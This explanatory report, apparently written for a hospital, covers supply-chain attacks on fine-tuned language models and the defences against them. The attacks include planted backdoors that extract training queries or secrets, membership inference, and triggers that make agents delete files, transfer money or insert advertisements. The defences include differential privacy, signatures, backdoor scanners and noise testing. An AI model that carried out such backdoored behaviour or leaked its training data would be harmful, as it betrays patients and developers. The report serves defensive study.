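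Most of the pictures recovered from a small image classifier with 64 traps were indistinguishable from the originals. Language models are harder to attack because a trap would otherwise catch single words from many sentences. Feng and Tramèr linked traps into groups so that each trap in a group responded to one position in the same sentence. They recovered some questions word for word from a BERT model fine-tuned on 5,452 short questions, and others with a few stray words at the end.

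The attack recovered at most dozens of records in each experiment, and the traps noticeably reduced accuracy. An image model that normally reached 95.0 per cent accuracy on one test reached 82.6 per cent with the traps in place, partly because pieces of the original model were removed to make room for them. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a supplier could compensate by starting with a larger model. They also report only runs in which the model remained useful, because they reasonably assume that a developer whose fine-tuning failed would try again with other settings.

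The hospital's drafting model differs from the attacked models, which were classifiers whose developers trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Most importantly, the attack requires the supplier to read the finished weights. The supplier can't do this if the hospital keeps the model on its own server, but can if the hospital publishes it. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a picture through queries alone, using fewer than 10,000, but they did so from a small network that accepted any numbers as input, whereas a chat window accepts only text.

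### Does the trap work on text generators?

The division fails with AdamW, the optimiser most people use for language models. On its first step, AdamW moves every parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the ratio keeps little more than the sign of each number in the record. Later steps mix in earlier gradients. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by making each neuron respond only to a narrow band of inputs, so that normally only one record updates it, and only once. The signs alone were often enough to identify most of the words. The attack recovered a sample passage almost perfectly with plain gradient descent, and in a garbled but easily understood form with AdamW.

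In their main experiments, they tested four language models with up to 3 billion parameters and reported recovering 59 to 79 per cent of the fine-tuning samples. One of their own results, for Qwen2-1.5B with AdamW, is below that range, at 53 per cent.

This was federated learning, however, so the attacker received the weight updates. The attacker also supplied the adapter containing the traps, and each user went through 800 records only once. LoRA's narrow matrices lose too much information to serve as the trap, although the attack still worked when the rest of the model used LoRA. For a hospital that trains alone and keeps its weights, the result mainly shows that generating text and using AdamW do not by themselves protect the data.

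### Was this patient in the data?

A supplier can also try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without recovering the record itself. This is called membership inference. If an HIV clinic fine-tuned a model on its own notes, confirming that a patient's note was in the data would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they were trained on, and ordinary membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a text was in the training data. Wen and colleagues found that a supplier can widen the difference. Before release, the supplier trains the base model heavily on the records it wants to test for, and also on ordinary text to keep the model useful. When the developer fine-tunes the model, the loss stays low on any of those records that are in the developer's data and rises on the others as the model partly forgets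 them.

The table shows the percentage of records in the fine-tuning data that the attacker correctly identified, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the records that were not in the data. Random guessing would correctly identify 1 per cent.

| Data and fine-tuning method | Honest base model | Prepared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, all weights | 2.4 | 93.3 |
| Personal details, all weights | 4.9 | 87.4 |
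| Personal details, LoRA | 2.0 | 32.6 |
| Personal details, LoRA with 4-bit weights | 1.6 | 4.9 |

In the medical test, Wen and colleagues mixed 150 records, each linking an invented patient to a rare disease, into real hospital notes and targeted half of those records. In the tests on personal details, they inserted each record ten times, which must have made it easier to memorize. The model in those tests had only 125 million parameters, though larger models generally leaked more.

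How much the supplier would learn from the attack on medical data depends on what it already suspects. The attack catches 93.3 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, so a positive answer multiplies the odds that someone is a member by 93.3. If the supplier thought a certain patient was equally likely to be in the data or not, a positive answer would make it about 99 per cent sure. If it were checking a list on which one person in a thousand was in the data, a positive answer would mean only an 8.5 per cent chance. The attack is therefore much more dangerous to someone the supplier has singled out.

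The supplier must already have the record it is checking, so it learns where the record was used but nothing new about its wording. Records of the same kind that the supplier had not targeted were also exposed, at a rate of 66.4 per cent in the test on personal details, so it does not need to have the exact record before releasing the model. It must also see the probabilities that the finished model assigns, which a patient portal that returns plain text does not show. When the supplier could see probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, the success rate on the targeted records fell from 87.4 to 44.8 per cent.

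### Asking the model to repeat the data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed most of these conditions in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. Their supplier has no records in advance and sees only the text that the finished model writes. It steals the queries in the fine-tuning data, which for the hospital are the patients' messages.

Before release, the supplier trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that begins with a given word. It also trains the model to indicate if its training data contains no such query. At first, the model can repeat only the supplier's examples. But after a developer fine-tunes it on new queries, the same instruction makes it repeat those queries.

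The attack works even though the supplier's training contains none of the developer's data. According to Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on queries teaches the model what users' messages look like, but a chat model normally uses this knowledge only when it continues the user's side of a conversation. In their account, the backdoor lets the model use this knowledge in its answers too, and fine-tuning updates the knowledge without removing that ability. In one example, they compared the words the model used after "Please" in its answers with the words it had learned to expect there from users. The divergence between the two was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

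They tested four models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The supplier used 5,000 general instructions, and the developer fine-tuned for five epochs on 5,000 others, with almost no overlap. To measure how close an answer *r* came to a real query *x*, they counted the tokens in the longest opening stretch *p* that the two shared:

$$\text{match}(r,x)=\frac{2\,|p|}{|x|+|r|}.$$

An exact copy scores 1. An answer that is 20 tokens long and agrees with a 20-token query on the first 10 scores 0.5.

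In the practical version, the supplier didn't know how the developer's queries began, so it tried common opening words from public datasets. It recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the 5,000 queries exactly. In the ideal version, the supplier knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, and the share reached 94.9 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Models without the backdoor also leak queries, but fewer. In one comparison, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the same fine-tuning, and the supplier's secret instruction extracted 39.6 per cent of the queries from the version with the backdoor and 9.1 per cent from the one without. Planting the backdoor didn't lower the models' scores on general tests.

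These figures assume the supplier can request a very large number of answers. The practical attack requested 2,000 for each opening word, so trying 50 words takes up to 100,000 answers. With 50 words, the supplier still recovered more than half the queries in many of the tests. The ideal attack used 200 answers for every query in the data, or a million in total. A public chatbot might serve that many without anyone noticing, but someone posing as a patient at the hospital could not get nearly as many. The supplier also has to guess which of the recovered queries are real and which are invented, although real ones tend to recur.

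Clean fine-tuning usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, but in this attack it puts the data the attacker wants into the model. Data recovery improved with more epochs of fine-tuning and levelled off after seven or eight. LoRA, which reduced membership inference a good deal, made almost no difference to data recovery for one model and only a modest difference for another. The attack also worked when the developer's data included 1,000 added examples of refusals to harmful requests.

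### Why the loss on queries matters

One of the developer's settings made an enormous difference. The loss can cover both the query and the reply in each example:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{query}}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reply}}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

The first sum rewards the model for predicting the patient's message and so for memorising it. A developer can leave this sum out, which is called masking the queries. But Zhang and colleagues point out that several popular training tools keep it by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL library they cite.

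When they masked the queries, the average match fell from 29.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the best match in ten attempts fell from 63.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both are lower than the 13.4 and 27.4 per cent for an honest model fine-tuned without masking. A hospital that computes the loss only on the staff's replies is therefore largely protected against this attack, perhaps without knowing it, but a hospital that kept the default may not be.

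Masking does not protect the replies, because the model has to learn from them. Staff repeat names, test results and drug doses in these replies. The experiment covered only queries, so it does not show how well a similar backdoor would recover replies.

Besides the supplier, a contributor to a shared fine-tuning dataset can steal other people's data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a contributor who added 50 poisoned examples raised the rate at which other people's instructions were extracted nearly verbatim to as much as 3.71 times normal. The best filter tested for finding the poisoned examples scored only 0.378, where 1 is perfect. A hospital that uses only its own messages avoids this attack but is still exposed to theft by the supplier.

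### Theft through the model's code

Attacks through the weights depend on what a model memorises easily. Passwords and access keys are hard to memorise because they look like random characters, may occur only once in the data and are unrelated to the words around them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which the supplier steals such secrets through the program code that comes with some models.

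This code handles every text that the model trains on. Hostile code can pick out strings that look like secrets and train the model on them repeatedly until it memorises them, all without an internet connection. After deployment, the attacker recovers the secrets by sending the model ordinary text queries, and a built-in check distinguishes real secrets from ones the model has made up.

The researchers inserted artificial secrets into three public datasets, where they made up about 0.37 per cent of the tokens, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA. The attacker recovered exact copies of 98.4 per cent of the secrets in programming data, 99.1 per cent in office emails and all of them in medical questions and answers. The models performed at most 3 per cent worse on their intended tasks than after clean fine-tuning. When the researchers tried Zhang and colleagues' approach,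 which works through the weights alone, it recovered none of the secrets.

Recovery fell when the models had more to memorise. When secrets made up 0.68 per cent of the tokens, 67 per cent of them were recovered from the 3-billion-parameter model and 85 per cent from an 8-billion-parameter model. Because the secrets were artificial, the tests measured how well a model memorises secrets more than how well secrets can be found in untidy records. The researchers tested detection separately on real company emails. Their code located nearly 99 per cent of the sensitive strings, though about one in eight to one in six of the strings it flagged were false alarms.

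The attack fails if the developer loads the weights with a program from a source it trusts instead of running the supplier's code. That isn't always convenient, because nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required the supplier's code when the researchers checked.

### What differential privacy promises

The attacks so far all need one record to leave a recognisable mark on the weights. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on the size of that mark. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

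$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that record. The δ is a tiny allowance for that guarantee to fail.

The formula limits how accurate membership inference can be. Let *S* be the set of results that lead the attacker to conclude that a record was in the data. The attacker's true-positive rate is then at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ε = 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most about 2.7 per cent, and ε = 4 allows about 55 per cent. At ε = 8, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is nearly 3,000, so the formula no longer rules out an almost perfect attack.

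The usual way to train with this guarantee is called DP-SGD. At each step the developer picks a random batch of records *B*, computes a separate gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> for each one, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g=\sum_{i\in B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

This directly counters the data trap, which needs one record to produce a huge gradient. Clipping limits each record's contribution to at most *C*, and noise is then added.

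The definition of differential privacy makes no assumption about the starting weights, so the guarantee holds even if the supplier designed every one of them. It also holds whatever the supplier does later, including querying the model with carefully designed inputs. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no computation on the fine-tuned model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again.

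A hostile supplier can deliberately cause the worst-case leakage that a privacy setting allows, which makes a loose setting, meaning a large ε, riskier. Practitioners often choose loose settings, and results on honest models seem to justify them. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that LoRA with ε = 10 brought membership inference on a 1-billion-parameter model close to guessing. Feng and Tramèr, however, prepared an image classifier in which one neuron responds strongly to a single target record and to nothing else, so that the record's whole permitted gradient lands in a known place. They calculated that an attacker who only queried the finished model would achieve 64 to 73 per cent of the promised ε. A developer who chose ε = 8 and hoped that the true leakage was negligible would be exposed to about 5.8. The network was small and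 its lower layers were frozen, but the result removes the main argument for choosing a loose setting with a model from an untrusted supplier.

The guarantee also covers one record at a time, and a patient may have written many. If ten of the hospital's messages come from the same person, the limit on what the model reveals about that person can be ten times as loose in ε. The cost adds up over stages of training as well. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, fine-tuned a Llama model on conversations between doctors and patients in three private stages, the first with SFT, the next to train a model that scores replies and the last with RL. The total is the sum:

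$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon_{\text{SFT}}+\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}+\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}.$$

A hospital that wanted a total of 3 would have to spend about 1 on each stage and put up with the extra noise.

### What it costs

In both studies that tested differential privacy against these attacks on language models, it stopped the theft but also removed much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on new problems and how well the attacker could reconstruct the training queries, both as percentages.

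| Privacy setting | Accuracy | Average match | Best match in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 50.9 | 83.0 |
| ε = 100 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| ε = 50 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| ε = 16 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| ε = 8 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| ε = 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Training also took about one and a half times as much time and memory. Extraction nearly stopped even at ε = 100, which is surprising because the formal privacy guarantee at that setting is worthless. One explanation is that noise and clipping kept the model from learning much at all, including the queries, which would also explain the low accuracy. If so, the results in the table reflect failed training more than privacy protection.

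Other developers might get better results. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that the method generally needs large datasets and very large batches, because the noise is then smaller relative to what the records have in common. Five thousand problems is a small dataset, and the hospital has half a million messages. Researchers are also finding ways to reduce the noise's effect on performance. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026), a more compact alternative to LoRA, with about 65,600 trained numbers, predicted text better than LoRA at every privacy setting tested. *DP-SelFT* (2026) improved results at the same guarantee by choosing which parts of the model receive the noisy updates. Nobody has yet repeated Zhang and colleagues' test with methods like these on a dataset the size of the hospital's, so it is unknown how much performance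 the hospital would lose.

Against hostile code, DP-SGD at ε = 4 cut the recovery of secrets from nearly all to none, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. The test also assumed that the hostile code would not interfere with DP-SGD. Because DP-SGD runs in the same process as the supplier's code, the researchers warn that the code could detect it and switch it off. The hospital would then file a privacy guarantee that the model did not meet. Differential privacy can therefore protect the hospital's messages from untrusted weights only if all the code in the training run comes from sources the hospital trusts.

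## Can a developer find or remove what the supplier planted?

A developer can find or remove some planted behaviours, but each defence works against only some attacks, and none can prove that a downloaded model is clean. The hospital could start by checking where the files came from, which is the easiest step. It could then inspect the model before fine-tuning, test it afterwards, and try to remove any planted behaviour it may have missed.

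### Checksums and signatures

A hash function is a public rule that turns a file's contents into a short number, called a checksum. With a modern hash function, changing a single weight gives a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. The hospital can therefore compute the checksum of its download and compare it with the one the supplier published. A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. The supplier makes the signature from the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify the signature, but not to forge one.

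These checks detect an altered copy that a re-uploader passes off as the original, provided the hospital gets the checksum or public key from somewhere the re-uploader does not control. If the hospital records the checksum of the version it inspects, it will also notice later changes, such as the altered templates in Düzgün's larger campaign, when it downloads the model again. The checksum has to cover everything the hospital uses, including any chat template in a separate file.

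Neither check shows how the model behaves. A hostile supplier can sign a backdoored model with its own genuine key, and an honest supplier will unknowingly sign a model whose pretraining data someone has poisoned. Microsoft similarly distinguishes malicious code in model files, for which malware scanners are a first line of defence, from hidden behaviour in the weights, which needs other methods.

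A supplier could in principle prove how it trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses cryptographic proofs that a given training program ran on given data. A valid proof can still miss a backdoor, because one of the paper's attacks tampers only with the random numbers used in training. So the customer would also have to supply those numbers, get proof that the supplier drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also suits only a customer who has specified the training method and the data, whereas the hospital wants a finished model because the supplier has already chosen both.

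### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that searches a language model for a backdoor and tries to reconstruct its trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no examples of the trigger and no further training.

The scanner can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. It narrows the search by relying on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. It works in four steps.

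1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that the model writes the message too. It repeats this with 510 different settings for generating text. Some of the results are close copies of poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar texts and extracts the strings that recur in them, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
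3. It puts each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a fixed threshold.

The score in the third step is an average over the set of prompts *P*:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

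where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part and a low score is suspicious. *L*<sub>attn</sub> measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger are linked mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed response. *L*<sub>div</sub> measures how probable the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is present.

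The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact, because backdoors often respond to fragments of the original. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88 per cent) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. It found all 12 in one family of models but only four of six in another. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models, and so was useless for checking a large repository, would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result.

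Bullwinkel and colleagues state several limits of their scanner. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and mainly fixed triggers, and they assumed that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore fragments of the trigger. The scanner also offers no formal guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes it as valuable as one layer of defence but unable to certify a large frontier model.

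The last step also requires more knowledge of the backdoor than the description suggests. It uses one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A hospital worried about a backdoor that steers patients towards a drug would need a different score, and some idea of what to look for in order to design it.

A backdoored model may not memorise its poisoned examples either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

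The scanner is therefore most useful against ordinary backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, whether a supplier, a re-uploader or a data poisoner planted them. If the trigger is the length of the conversation, as in *MetaBackdoor*, there is no string for the scanner to reconstruct. If a model starts misbehaving only after fine-tuning, there is no working trigger to find until then.

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

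### Comparison with a trusted model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a way to find suspicious subjects without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The defender takes a trusted model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is the activity in layer *l* on prompt *x*, the remaining difference is

$$s(x)=\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert .$$

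The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. This means *s*(*x*) should be large where the two behaviours differ.

One version of this measure compares only the direction of the activity. On that version, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in eight backdoored models. The hospital does not have those prompts, so it would depend on similar ones, which scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and less than one in two of the models. The researchers knew the triggers and designed a few groups of prompts in the 5,180-prompt test pool to be close to them. They reasonably argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a hospital's collection of patient messages might not.

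The method does not depend on how the attacker planted the behaviour, so it could also help against a supplier who edits the weights directly. The researchers tried to evade it by training a backdoored model to keep its activity close to the trusted model's, but this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, the defender needs a model it trusts. The method also produces only a ranked list of prompts, so someone still has to work out what the suspect model does differently on them. The eight backdoors were already active when the researchers examined the models, so it is unknown whether the method would find behaviour that becomes active only after fine-tuning.

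### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

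"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that buys a program for deciding loan applications. The supplier could secretly sell applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the program approves them.

Their first construction uses a digital signature inside the model. It treats one part of the input as a message *m* and another part, such as those last digits, as a possible signature σ. If *h* is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

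$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else, even after reading the weights, can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions easy to compute but hard to reverse. Black-box testing therefore cannot detect the backdoor. White-box inspection might, because the model contains extra components that check signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide them.

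Their second construction withstands white-box inspection too, but applies to much simpler networks. One of these, known as random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Honest training draws the *g*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the *w*<sub>i</sub>. The attacker instead draws each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that its inner product with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

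$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classification. Distinguishing the attacker's *g*<sub>i</sub> from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the newest cryptography relies on these problems being hard. A similar construction works for ordinary single-layer networks, under a different assumption. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the first construction.

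This result doesn't transfer directly to the hospital's model, which is a text generator with many trained layers. The attack has weaknesses even in its own setting. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better, so the key gives the attacker little advantage.

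#### Surviving further training

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into another of similar size that computes exactly the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Fine-tuning it by gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged, however long the training runs and whatever data it uses.

For example, a model could run three identical copies of a network and output the middle of their three answers. Changing one weight affects only one copy, and the other two still agree, so the output stays the same. The slope for each weight is therefore zero, which makes the whole gradient zero.

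A hospital that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the model learned nothing, so a supplier would want to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist gradient descent. They left open whether the backdoors that withstand white-box inspection can also resist it, so their theorems do not provide a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and certain to survive fine-tuning. The persistence result also covers only gradient descent, not random noise or compression.

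#### Later results

Several researchers have tried to extend the white-box result to more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says that a method based on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates, covers language models in theory but is still impractical. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) instead present methods for hiding backdoors in already trained image classifiers. The second paper also describes earlier work on language models with backdoors that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. An inspector might still be able to tell that such a model has been altered.

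Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for some networks with many layers, in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the honest and backdoored versions. The first layer must compress *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m* with fixed random weights, and the later layers must stretch or shrink differences between inputs only within certain limits. The inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), so it shrinks as the compression gets stronger. The backdoor lets its maker change any input a great deal while the output stays almost the same, which could hide something from a classifier. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models or networks whose first layer the developer retrains.

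A result from October 2026 favours defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. Suppose that training on a set *S* of such examples produces a working backdoor. A defender with an equally large set can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers:

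$$h_S(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),x\big),$$

where *B* is 1 if the planted behaviour appears on input *x* and 0 if it does not. A trigger rule too complicated for the defender to learn in this way would also be too complicated for the attacker to teach the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

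This helps most when someone has poisoned an honest supplier's data and investigators have already collected examples of the trigger. It helps much less when the hospital is deciding whether to trust a downloaded model, because the hospital has no such examples. Kaneko explicitly excludes suppliers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

### Testing after fine-tuning, and rehearsing it cheaply

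The simplest defence against behaviour that fine-tuning activates is to test the model again afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend this, and note that the behaviour in their experiments emerged after only a few hundred steps. A hospital could therefore do a short trial run and test the result before paying for a full run.

The tests have to cover more than the skill the hospital is teaching the model. If the model inserts an advertisement in 1 per cent of its answers, a tester who reads 300 answers to varied questions has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The tester also has to recognise it as an advertisement, which is easier when a fast-food chain appears in an answer about history than when a drug appears in an answer about blood pressure.

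Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest a test that takes less computation, which is to change the weights without training them and see whether hidden behaviour appears. The developer can add random noise to each layer or store the weights with fewer bits. The table shows how often, in per cent, their attacked 1-billion-parameter advertising model named the company. The size of the noise is the length of the random change to each layer, treated as a single vector.

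| Attacked model | Unchanged | Noise of size 0.5 | Noise of size 1 | Noise of size 2 | Noise of size 3 | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 91.8 |
| Prepared without noise | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 55.5 |

Noise triggered the advertising about twice as often as the most effective fine-tuning, which triggered it 48.3 per cent of the time. Adding noise might therefore expose a hostile supplier even if fine-tuning with the hospital's own data and settings would have left the behaviour dormant. Noise also revealed the advertising in the second row's model, which is encouraging because the supplier had not trained that model to misbehave under noise. But noise of size 1 revealed almost nothing in that model, and storing the weights with 8 bits had no effect on either model, so a developer should try several disturbances of different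 strengths.

The evidence comes from one attack on one small model. Advertising is also easy to count, because an untampered model almost never produces it. Weakened refusals would be harder to interpret because strong noise damages any model, so the hospital would need to add the same noise to an untampered model for comparison. A supplier who expected this test might train the model to show the planted behavior only after fine-tuning, and not under noise. Apparently nobody has tested whether that is possible.

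A 4-bit test should also catch some of the models that Zhan, Egashira and colleagues prepared to misbehave after compression. But in one of their tests, the result depended heavily on the sample text used for compression, so one clean result is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

Testing after fine-tuning misses any behaviour that still needs a secret trigger, such as the keyword in one version of Gloaguen and colleagues' attack. Ordinary test questions also do not show whether the supplier can extract the hospital's messages from the model. To guard against extraction, the hospital would need to train with differential privacy or keep the supplier from querying the model.

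### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

Because the hospital can't be sure that its tests would find a backdoor, it could treat the model as though it had one. Huang and colleagues studied a defense in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to simulated office, banking and household tools. The trigger could be the user's location, the network address, the language or an unusually formal style, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. Before the defence was applied, every backdoor worked nearly 100 per cent of the time with its trigger and almost never without it. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the planted action.

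Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. The original remained fully active in 15 runs and partly active in 10. In another 19, its trigger still worked but caused the defender's planted action instead. A defender using this method should therefore choose a harmless action, in case the second step fails. The original backdoor never persisted unchanged when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages, but the defender cannot know which type to choose.

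Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed most of the remaining backdoors. One version trained it to carry on with the user's task when the trigger appeared. This brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs, but reduced success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. The other version trained it to mention the trigger and decline the planted action, which brought the backdoor's success rate below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs.

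An attacker can make this defence less effective by planting several backdoors. When a model already had two to four, planting another erased only about 36 per cent of them. When the developer then unlearned the added backdoor, the success rate of the attacker's backdoors still fell below 5 per cent in 19 of 21 cases.

These are good results for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but they come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated tasks. The researchers planted the backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, not with attacks like PersistBD, which prepare a backdoor to survive further training. It is also hard to tell how much of the initial 56 per cent was due to the second backdoor, since clean fine-tuning alone greatly weakened ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. A hospital that used the method wouldn't know which trigger to test, so it could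 not measure whether the method had worked.

#### Traces inside the repaired model

Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired model using a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes more likely. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten in some intermediate layers.

These traces don't necessarily mean that the backdoor still works, because a model can represent a trigger internally without acting on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch language and found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Disabling many of those features rarely prevented the switch. The features that did control the behaviour were mostly in the main stream of activity that connects the layers.

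The traces might still make the backdoor easier to restore. Sha and colleagues found that cleaned image classifiers relearned their backdoors much faster than models that had never had one. Huang and colleagues' experiments end once the model has unlearned the second backdoor. A hospital would probably then train the repaired model on its own messages, and nobody has shown that the original backdoor would stay gone. Repairing the model after the last round of training, or at least repeating the repair then, would be safer.

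### Other ways to remove or neutralise hidden behaviour

Targeted latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's internal activity that bring out a specified kind of bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The defender does not need to know the trigger, because changing the internal activity can bring out the behaviour without it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested. The defender still has to specify the bad behaviour, which is feasible for answering dangerous requests but much harder for a subtle preference for one company's drug.

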